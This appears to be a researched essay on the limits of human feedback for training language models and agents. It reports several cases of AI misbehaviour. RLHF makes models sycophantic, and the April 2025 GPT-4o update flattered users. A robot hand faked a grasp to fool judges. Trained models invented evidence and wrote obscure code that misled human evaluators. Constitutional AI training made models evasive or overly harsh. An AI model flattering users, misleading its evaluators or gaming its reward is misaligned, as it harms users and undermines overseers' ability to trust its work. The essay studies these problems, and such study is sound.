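A reward model averages over many pairs in a similar way. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons make this estimate more precise, but the developer would want the flattering answer to score lower than the better one. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the error. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives the flattering one 98% of the time.

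Random errors shrink the gap between scores, but the better answer keeps the higher score. This fits the 2026 scaling experiment described earlier, where gains still grew roughly with the logarithm of the dataset's size after random errors reversed about a third of the labels. In the summarization project, taking the majority choice of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but required three times as many judgments.

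Developers often try to clean their data by discarding judgments that disagree with the rest. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a public dataset whose creators used up to five annotators per sample, kept the three who agreed most, and removed annotators they did not trust. After cleaning, agreement on helpfulness reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.706, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports only 0.389 for preferences from the same dataset, and 0.268 for another dataset with four annotators per pair.

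High agreement after this kind of selection is weak evidence of quality. If five people guess at random between two answers, at least three will always choose the same one, so keeping the three who agree most produces perfect agreement even though their choices contain no information. The effect is weaker on finer rating scales, but selection still inflates agreement. Selection for agreement also keeps any error that most annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions create such errors by shifting many annotators' judgments in the same direction.

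### Agreeable answers and the GPT-4o update

Annotators' preference for agreement is a well-studied example of systematic error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this preference passes from annotators to models and produces sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is wrong. Among the answers a model gives before RLHF, the paper compares the average reward of those that endorse the user's belief with that of the rest. Optimization initially makes the model more sycophantic if the endorsing answers score higher, and less if they score lower. Such gaps were common in the experiments, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that stops the increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible.

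Better instructions may reduce the bias at its source. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to focus on the substance of answers, then used a language model to classify their written reasons. Only 1.4% of the reasons mentioned factors related to sycophancy, such as similarity to the prompt, and 5.9% mentioned style. But annotators can't report influences they didn't notice, and flattery may work best when people don't notice it.

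In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

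Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users liked the model. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

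The model therefore got worse when OpenAI added more human feedback, and the company missed the problem because users approved of the model. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. Casual ratings from users may also be less reliable than ratings from trained annotators with written guidelines.

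### Work that people cannot easily check

Casper and colleagues divide the problems with human feedback into those that developers could address with better methods and those that RLHF cannot fully solve. They put annotators' lack of time, attention and information in the first group. Companies often pay annotators per example, which rewards cutting corners, and some annotators may have a chatbot do the work. Information was missing in one experiment where people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to appear to grasp an object by moving between it and the camera. A second camera angle could have exposed this, but more judges looking at the same images would have made the same mistake.

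Annotators' expertise is a similar constraint. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that its human annotators may not be experts in every type of maths and coding problem, and the researchers joined in the later annotation.

Casper and colleagues see a fundamental limit in people's inability to judge work that is too hard for them. They cite an experiment in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. People may miss more errors as models take on harder work, and training on their approval then rewards models for those errors. OpenAI researchers had warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that a model trained on one group's judgments can exploit quirks in how that group labels, and that tests using the same group will not reveal the problem.

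### Does RLHF make people worse judges?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in that time. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

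The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model specific to the task and once with a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then evaluated outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

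| Setting | Share of judgments that were wrong, before → after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The generated programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly more time on these programs, so laziness does not explain the result.

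*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reanalysis by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll published by ICLR Blogposts, cast serious doubt on the question-answering results. The original code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, and it never gave the reward models the passage at all. The policy could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

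The three then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the reward model and the policy the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and truncated it for the policy, accuracy was barely above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. In the programming data, they found that the code had truncated roughly a third of the prompts.

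The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates the situation of real judges, who have no time to check long sources. The original paper had not described the setup this way. It presented the results as a consequence of standard practice, and the reanalysis makes that claim hard to accept for the question-answering task.

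The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that, when the reward cannot track correctness, training can make answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. In the original team's control runs, which rewarded correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

### Expert judges, assisted judges and generalization

The simplest remedy is to hire better judges. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to have relevant degrees for science and maths tasks, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Reward models trained on the resulting 40,000 samples scored about 10 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than the best earlier ones. Expertise may not explain the whole gain, since the dataset was also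 over four times as large as its predecessor and covered more kinds of task. The team measured agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.89) after filtering the data for agreement.

Training and checking annotators probably helps too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an algorithm to flag labels that were probably wrong. The algorithm flagged 39% of an early Anthropic dataset from crowdworkers, but only 3.6% of the original HelpSteer, whose annotators had to pass a training course. Nobody had checked the flagged labels by hand, so the difference between the datasets is more informative than the exact percentages.

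Some tasks will eventually also be too hard for experts to judge, so some researchers train models to help people judge. Jan Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments from his time at OpenAI, described a model that critiques code. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and documented them, and the team trained the model to point out such flaws. It became better at finding inserted bugs. The researchers then asked people to tell correct programs from incorrect ones without running them. People with the model's help were more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

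He expected a stronger critic to produce a clearer effect. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this result may understate the effect critiques can have now, although the errors people need to find may also have become subtler.

In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that others can check. They trained it to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, a second model to write wrong solutions that the checker would accept, and the checker to tell the two apart. Over successive rounds of training, people with 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's work. Ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness made people's judgments less accurate. However, the more checkable model fell well short of the performance it could have reached.

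Developers may also be able to train a model on tasks people judge well and rely on it to generalize to harder ones. Leike's team tested a version of this by training a large model on labels from a smaller one, which stood in for a human judge. The large model did noticeably better than the smaller one on a range of language tasks, but hardly better at predicting human preferences, the task closest to RLHF.

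Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale once models become smarter than the people judging them, and that training would then fail to bring out some of the models' abilities. He also said that the argument rests on an analogy, because people make different errors than small models do. He added that people in 2024 could still usually tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

### Whether quality or quantity runs short first

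Money can buy more judgments or better ones, and when errors are random, more judgments can partly make up for lower quality. In the example above, raising the share of correct labels from 70% to 78% takes three times as many judgments, and reaching 92% takes eleven times as many. Filtering is expensive too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 1,047 judgments but used only 291 to train and test its reward model, after removing repeats, suspect annotations, ties and slight preferences.

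Collecting more labels does not correct errors that annotators share. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) gives an extreme case from simulated control tasks, which do not involve language models. In two sets of human comparisons, 55% and 60% of the choices contradicted the true reward, more than the 50% expected from random choices. The researchers concluded that label quality was the main bottleneck on their method's performance there.

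None of these experiments compares better judgments with more judgments at equal cost for a modern language model, so which matters more can only be inferred from how the errors behave. For ordinary chat, developers already have large datasets, and adding to them brings diminishing returns. Correcting a shared bias would probably help more than collecting another batch of similar comparisons. For work that annotators cannot check, quality is the constraint from the first label. Quantity is more likely to be the first constraint on new tasks that people can judge reliably but few have judged so far.

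## Why is feedback on long agent tasks harder to obtain?

A person comparing two chatbot replies can usually read both in a minute or two. To compare two attempts at an agent task, a reviewer has to follow what the agent did in each. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test for models that judge computer-using agents, defines the record of an attempt, called a trajectory, as the task followed by repeated screenshots, reasoning and actions. If each attempt has 200 steps and the reviewer spends ten seconds on each step, one comparison takes over an hour.

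Results can also arrive late. Unit tests show within minutes whether a program works, but a marketing plan may take months to succeed or fail. A developer can run a thousand such projects at once, but the policy still cannot learn from their results until months later. Meta's weekly rounds of new comparisons would be impossible on such tasks.

The third difficulty is that training has to use a verdict on a whole attempt to change the probabilities of individual actions. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the praise or blame.

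### Sharing one verdict among many actions

*RoDiF* (2026), a paper on training robots from human feedback, has people compare whole episodes because labelling every action would take too much work. The method then assumes that each action in the preferred episode was probably better than the corresponding action in the other. One comparison of two 200-action episodes therefore becomes 200 comparisons of actions.

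Many of those comparisons can be wrong. Suppose one agent opens three irrelevant files before fixing a bug, while another goes straight to the right file but breaks the program with its last edit. The reviewer prefers the first attempt, so under the rule, training makes the agent more likely to open irrelevant files and less likely to go straight to the right one. Such errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, because going straight to the right file should be more common in successful attempts than in failed ones. But longer tasks need more comparisons for the errors to cancel out.

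A rough calculation shows how the number of attempts needed grows with task length. Suppose the quality of the result is the sum of T independent contributions, one from each step, each with standard deviation s. A trainer who wants to learn the effect of one step has to detect it against the variation from all the others, which has standard deviation s√(T−1). Averaging over n attempts reduces this to s√((T−1)/n). Making the noise as small as the typical effect of a step therefore takes T−1 attempts, which is 9 for a ten-step task and 199 for a 200-step task. A pass-or-fail verdict would require more attempts because it contains less information than an exact quality score. Real steps are not independent, and a single early mistake can ruin everything after it, so the calculation indicates only that longer tasks need more attempts.

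Credit assignment is easier when people are shown shorter pieces of behaviour, such as the one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges this advantage but still compares whole trajectories. The paper simulates human choices, which requires a rule for what a person would prefer. Earlier research had found that assuming people prefer the clip that collects more reward does not match human judgments, so the paper bases its simulated choices on regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best that was possible.

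If an agent spends ten steps backing up files before a risky change, those steps show no visible progress, but a sensible reviewer might approve of them because of what comes next. Judging a short piece of an agent's work may therefore require knowing much of the rest, which reduces the time saved by reviewing only that piece.

### Outcome feedback and step feedback

Developers can reward an agent for its final result or for its individual steps. Outcome feedback is easy to collect if a computer can check the result, and it leaves the agent free to find methods that no reviewer would think of. But it also rewards attempts that succeeded by luck or by cheating, and it provides almost no guidance on tasks where every attempt fails. Step feedback can identify the mistake in a failed attempt and reward the good work that came before it. But it requires far more judgments, and for each one the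 judge must know what a good step looks like.

*StainFlow* (2026), which covers agents that operate apps through their screens, shows that feedback on each step requires many more judgments than feedback on the outcome. For outcome feedback, rules supplied with the test environment check each attempt once. The step-based methods use a model as the judge. One of them collects the full trajectory and then judges each step repeatedly to decide which ones were milestones. StainFlow reduces this to at most two calls to the judge per step, but that can still mean 400 calls for an attempt with 200 steps. With human reviewers, the number of judgments would also grow with the number of steps.

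Imperfect step judgments can still be useful. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) trained a reward model to judge single steps, then used it to train an agent. This produced 84.6% of the improvement that training on correct labels gave in choosing the right type of action, and 68.8% of the improvement in getting the action exactly right. The comparison used a fixed dataset with a reference answer for each step. In open-ended work, several next steps may be equally good, which makes step labels harder to define.

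### How much information a judgment carries

A choice between two attempts answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempts are. It carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If one answer had probability p, the average information is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0.08 when p is 0.99. The same formula applies to a pass-or-fail check, with p as the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts gets about 0.0015 bits per attempt, so it needs almost 700 attempts to receive one bit.

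Reviewer mistakes reduce the information further. If a reviewer picks the better of two attempts 84% of the time, each choice carries only 1 − H(0.84), or about 0.37 bits, of information about which is better. A ranking also contains less information than its number of comparisons suggests. Nine outputs can be ordered in 9! ways, so a ranking of them carries at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, even though it includes 36 comparisons.

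Reviewers can provide more than a single choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people who compare two clips of an agent's behaviour also record the reasons for their preference. The reward model is trained to predict both the choice and the reasons. It assigns a reward to each step, and the clip with the higher total is the one it predicts people will prefer. Picking one of eight equally likely reasons would add three bits to the one from the comparison. Marking each of 200 steps as right or wrong could in principle provide 200 bits, although much less if most of the marks are easy to predict. A person who has spent an hour reading two trajectories can therefore provide much more information than which one was better, provided the training method uses it.

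### Toby Ord's calculation

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares the information available to a model in reinforcement learning and in pretraining. In pretraining, a model predicts a token and then sees the right one. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of around 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 after accounting for some tokens being much more common than others. A model that has already learned a lot about language can predict most of that information from the context. Ord estimates that for most of pretraining, about 3 bits per token are left to learn.

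He checked this against GPT-4, which he assumed had about 10¹² parameters, enough to store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text. That gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match was closer than he had expected, since it would mean that the model stored nearly all the information available to it.

Reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task gives at most one bit of feedback, at the end of an attempt. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a maths competition, and a later version used about 23,000. At those lengths, the model receives less than 0.0001 bits of feedback per token.

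Agent tasks take longer. The evaluation organisation METR let OpenAI's o3 use up to about 16 million tokens, input and output combined, on each task in one of its test suites. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that a typical attempt produced about a million tokens of output. Training on such tasks would therefore yield less than one bit of information per million tokens generated, around a millionth of what pretraining yields for similar computation.

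Ord expects the gap to widen as agents take on longer work. He quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman on training models for month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make ..." Newman's remark applies to a single project, but a developer could run many in parallel at greater expense.

Ord's figures are for tasks that a machine can check. If a person compares two attempts of a million tokens each, the comparison yields one bit and uses two million tokens of computation plus the reviewer's time. Automatic checks give no more bits per attempt than a human verdict does, so learning from verdicts on long tasks takes a lot of computation per bit whether a person or a machine gives them. The calculation alone therefore does not show that human feedback is the scarce input.

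### Why a few bits can be enough

Ord gives several caveats to his argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less from pretraining text. A developer can award partial credit, which provides more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from such a score. The bits also differ in value, since whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little.

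*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, develops this last point into a reply. Its author initially agreed with Ord's reasoning but could not reconcile it with the results. Reinforcement learning often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, each using many attempts, and sometimes produces large gains within ten steps. The author's explanation is that a success signal provides very little information, but all of it concerns the task, while pretraining provides a huge amount of information about predicting text, most of which has little to do with any particular task.

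The post supports this by comparing two training methods. A developer can train a model to imitate only an agent's successful attempts, token by token, which gives the model information about every token. The author says this works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts, because the model also learns to reproduce thousands of incidental details. The author calls the whole explanation speculative.

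A large improvement might need only a few bits of information. As a simplified example, suppose a model already has all the skills for a task but fails because of one bad habit, which could be any of 1,000 equally likely candidates. Identifying the habit takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so ten perfectly informative yes-or-no results could be enough, even if the model needed trillions of tokens to acquire the skills.

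The example also shows the limit of the reply, which works only if the model already has the skills. The blog post acknowledges that reinforcement learning cannot teach a model language from scratch and needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Ordinary internet text contains too few examples of agents at work, so developers add a stage before reinforcement learning called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict data resembling the behaviour they want. If this is right, developers could run short of examples of good agent work before they run short of judgments of it.

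The blog post also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants, which human judgments of long tasks often don't do. If reviewers approve an agent's work because its final report sounds convincing, the signal is just as concentrated, but it trains the agent to write convincing reports.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning has succeeded because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining gives models breadth. On both accounts, progress will be uneven, with the largest gains on the tasks developers choose to train.

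In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation at the time of use typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

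A commenter raised a mathematical objection to linking the two findings. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computation per bit throughout training, every gain would require 10,000 times as much computation, but the returns would not diminish any faster. They would diminish faster only if efficiency fell during training. Ord agreed that the shortage of information could not explain the whole pattern, but thought it might explain part of it, since attempts can grow longer during training.

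### Cotra's 2022 scenario and a reply

Arguments about long tasks and sparse rewards predate current agents, so some of the early forecasts can now be checked against what happened. In a 2022 essay, Ajeya Cotra called human feedback on diverse tasks the most straightforward route to very powerful AI. Her hypothetical model, Alex, works at an ordinary computer. It first learns to predict text and other data, then to imitate what people do on their computers, and finally trains by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task.

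Human feedback in this scenario includes much more than comparisons. Alex's reward for writing software depends on how efficiently the code runs, what bugs a compiler or reviewer finds, and what people think of the code's style. For business advice, the reward combines how promising the ideas sound with how well they turn out. The human evaluators may also defer entirely to an automatic score, such as a game's.

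One commenter, a PhD student at the University of Cambridge, saw approximately zero chance that reinforcement learning from human feedback would produce an AI able to carry out the whole cycle of scientific research, including generating hypotheses, designing experiments, and judging which ideas and papers are good. The commenter argued that people find it hard to give good feedback on this work, that rewards would be rare, and that each attempt could take an extremely long time. The method had worked in restricted settings with short episodes and frequent, accurate feedback, so the commenter expected that extending it would take several fundamental breakthroughs.

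Another commenter replied that a similar argument five years earlier would have ruled out many things that language models had since learned to do. A separate reply pointed out that in some fields, such as mathematics, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so long episodes don't necessarily make the feedback unreliable.

Both replies have held up well so far. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, June 2025) credits reinforcement learning with the rapid progress of reasoning models, including higher scores on real software engineering tasks. Ord also counts hard mathematics and software engineering among its successes. According to the 2026 blog post, the algorithms behind these results are simple by the standards of earlier research and differ only slightly from long-established methods. So, at least for work with a reliable automatic check, training on long episodes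 with rare rewards did not require a fundamentally new algorithm. A strong pretrained model made up for much of the missing information.

These successes came mainly from tasks where a computer could check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about the parts of research that the Cambridge commenter worried about most, such as judging whether a hypothesis is worth testing. A model may get better at such judgments by generalising from checkable work, but these successes do not show how much better.

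Current practice resembles Cotra's scenario in moving from prediction to examples of agent behaviour and then to reinforcement learning. But automatic checks appear to provide more of the reward than the name "human feedback on diverse tasks" suggests. AI companies publish few details of how they train their agents, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much more.

### Christiano and Habryka on how agents would be built

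Paul Christiano's 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* describes a different kind of agent, such as AutoGPT, which called a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. Such an agent pursues a goal through "individual steps that a human would rate highly". Because the model's estimate of what people would approve of influences every step, nobody has to define a measurable goal for the whole task, and Christiano considered such agents unusually safe.

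Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning in complicated environments, where the reward depends on the overall result. He thought this would be the fastest way to build capable agents, but among the worst for making them easy to understand and control. He also doubted that breaking tasks into pieces people can follow improved performance much, and pointed out that AutoGPT did not work.

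In reply, Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than those from RLHF. He also expected models trained this way to keep writing out reasoning that people can at least superficially follow, dividing tasks into understandable parts, and using tools through interfaces made for people. Habryka expected end-to-end training to make a big difference, and he expected written reasoning to become a less faithful record of how models reach their answers.

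Another participant took a middle position, expecting that end-to-end training would probably produce better agents but was expensive, so for many tasks developers would first assemble a passable agent from prompts and supporting code. Their example was Voyager, which played Minecraft fairly well using a language model and several such components.

Research on computer-using agents has since moved in Habryka's direction. *STEP* (2025) trained agents by reinforcement learning on 128 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a test in a real computer environment with tasks including office work, web browsing and system management. The agents attempted each task 16 times. The paper also uses AndroidWorld, where programs check success on 116 tasks across 20 phone apps. These are academic experiments and may differ from what the leading companies do, but Patel and AJ also attribute the companies' recent progress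 to reinforcement learning.

Christiano therefore seems to have underestimated how much end-to-end training would add. His prediction about the form of agents' behaviour has been more accurate, since reasoning models write out their thoughts and computer-using agents use screens designed for people. But an agent rewarded for results has no direct incentive to take steps that people would rate highly, even if each step looks familiar.

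Christiano also discussed process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer evaluates each action, perhaps after reading the agent's justification for it, and the reward does not depend on what happens when the agent carries the action out. He thought there was a good chance that this would not be competitive, in which case developers would need new techniques or would have to let outcomes influence the reward to some extent. The choice between rewarding steps and rewarding outcomes strongly affects how much human feedback developers need. Rewarding steps requires a person, or a model that imitates a person's judgment, throughout the task, while rewarding checkable outcomes requires tasks and a way to score them.

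### Preference data for agents

Researchers still collect human preferences over agent behaviour, but in much smaller amounts than for chat. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a dataset of 1,130 examples in which people compared plans for repairing damage on a computer. The researchers trained a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters on 90% of the examples, and the agent uses this model to score possible plans before it acts.

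Comparing plans avoids much of the work of reviewing long trajectories. The reward model's input, including the scenario and the plan, was limited to 1,100 tokens, so annotators had about as much to read as in a chat comparison. However, they judged proposed actions rather than results, and a plan that reads well may still fail.

Experiments that train on preferences over whole trajectories are more common in robotics and driving. *VL-DPO* (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to improve a model that plans a car's path. DPO trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. The training also included imitation of the path that people had rated best. With only three human preference pairs per scene, the model scored 8.01 on a measure of human approval, compared with below 7.44 for the original model, but part of the gain came from imitation.

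When the researchers replaced the human pairs with up to eleven pairs per scene from a model that interprets images and text, the score rose to 8.16. The experiment does not show whether the gain came from better preferences or just from having more of them. Driving also differs from office work because a person can see a short path at a glance.

Price is one reason to collect fewer human comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a human comparison of ordinary model responses costs $2 to $5, and recommends a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. At those prices, even the smallest dataset would cost $200,000 to $500,000, and a comparison that takes an hour would cost far more than $5. Human datasets for agents are small, but that does not prove a shortage. Developers may collect few comparisons because automatic checks already work for the tasks they train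 on.

Some teams produce preference pairs for agents without human comparisons. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a program edits an agent's trajectory while keeping its final answer, then labels the edited version as preferred. Each type of edit produced between 986 and 4,446 pairs. The researchers trained the same starting model on each set, and most sets greatly reduced the cost of running the agent. But the largest set made training unstable, and the best accuracy came from a set of only 1,175 pairs. Both versions of a trajectory have the same answer, so the pairs train the agent to work more efficiently but contain no direct information about which answers are right.

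*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses people mainly to check labels produced by models. Three models score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers take the median. They pair trajectories with different scores, have another model compare the two, and keep the pair only if that comparison agrees with the scores. For a sample of the pairs, two human annotators then choose the trajectory they prefer, which shows how closely the models' preferences match theirs.

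## Can AI judges and automatic checks replace human labels?

Developers can reward a model without asking a person to compare its outputs. They can have another model compare or score the outputs, have a program check them against a known answer or a set of tests, or have a model grade them against a written list of criteria. All three methods still depend on human work, but developers can reuse much of it.

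### Principles in place of labels

An early use of AI feedback was to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those labels with 16 principles in plain English. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The Anthropic researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, then had it criticise and rewrite each answer according to a randomly chosen principle. They trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate language model used one of the principles to estimate the probability that each was the better one. These probabilities became the labels for a reward model, and the rest of the training followed ordinary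 RLHF.

People still provided a lot of input. The AI judge made 182,831 comparisons about harm, but people made the 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, 43% of the reward model's data. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers compared the finished models.

The crowdworkers rated the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, at a given level of helpfulness. But the test favoured the new method, because the human labels followed older instructions. When Anthropic collected those labels, it asked workers to pick the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies. For the test, it told them to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained any objection. Principles are easier to update, because a developer that changes its mind about good behaviour can edit a sentence and have a model relabel everything, instead of paying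 people to start again.

Too much training against the AI labels caused overoptimization. The assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

### AI and human feedback compared

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human feedback directly. Google researchers used a large version of the language model PaLM 2 to label pairs of answers, then trained one copy of a much smaller version on those labels and another copy on human labels.

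People preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model's summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people liked the two trained models about equally in direct comparisons. On prompts about harm, people rated 88% of replies from the model trained on AI feedback harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained on human feedback. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

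The judge did not have to be larger than the model it was training. When the small version of PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, people preferred the trained model's summaries 68% of the time. In another experiment, the small model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model, and the figure rose to 74%. Rating answers directly also removes one of the main reasons for collecting feedback in rounds, because there are no stored comparisons to go out of date.

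These results cover summaries and short dialogues. People often disagree about which summary is better, so an AI judge can match human labels on that task without being very accurate. The experiments do not show that an AI judge can replace an expert who spends an hour reviewing an agent's work.

AI judges also have biases. Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers could change which one the judge chose, especially when the judge was small, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This works for a bias that researchers know about and can cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes AI feedback as using a model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers an answer in place of the probability itself. A bias in that estimate can carry over into the trained policy, just as a bias shared by human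 annotators can. The review also describes research on correcting plentiful AI labels with a small set of good human ones.

### Judges that reason before they choose

Many recent reward models write an analysis of two answers before choosing one. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with using such judges for reinforcement learning, which needs a number for each answer. Developers often use the probability that the judge assigns to its choice. But once the judge has explained why answer A is better, that probability is usually close to 1, whether A is slightly or much better.

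The *RRC* method uses rankings instead. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of comparisons it wins. With four answers, the best might win three comparisons and the worst none. To save compute, the judge can instead compare each answer with a small fixed set of answers from another model. It can also repeat each comparison several times and take the majority choice.

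The researchers tested this on a policy with 8 billion parameters. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, was 27.4% before reinforcement learning, 35.8% after training on the judge's probabilities and 41.3% after training on rankings with eight votes per comparison. AlpacaEval 2 is also scored by a model, so these figures reflect another model's ratings. Adding more votes per comparison kept improving results, with diminishing returns.

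The judge still learned from 40,500 human preferences with written explanations. They came from HelpSteer3, the dataset whose annotators had relevant degrees and work experience. The *RRC* method uses compute to get more out of that dataset. If the policy writes 16 answers to each of the 7,500 training prompts, and the judge compares each answer with eight others and votes eight times on each comparison, the judge makes 7.7 million judgments in one pass, about 190 for every human preference it learned from.

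### Automatic checks in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how far a model can improve when a program supplies the rewards. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only reinforcement learning. A program checked the model's final answers to maths questions against the known answers and ran tests on its code. The model received one reward for correct work and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

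R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times. The training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1 each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their rewards are the same, and the model learns nothing about correctness from the group.

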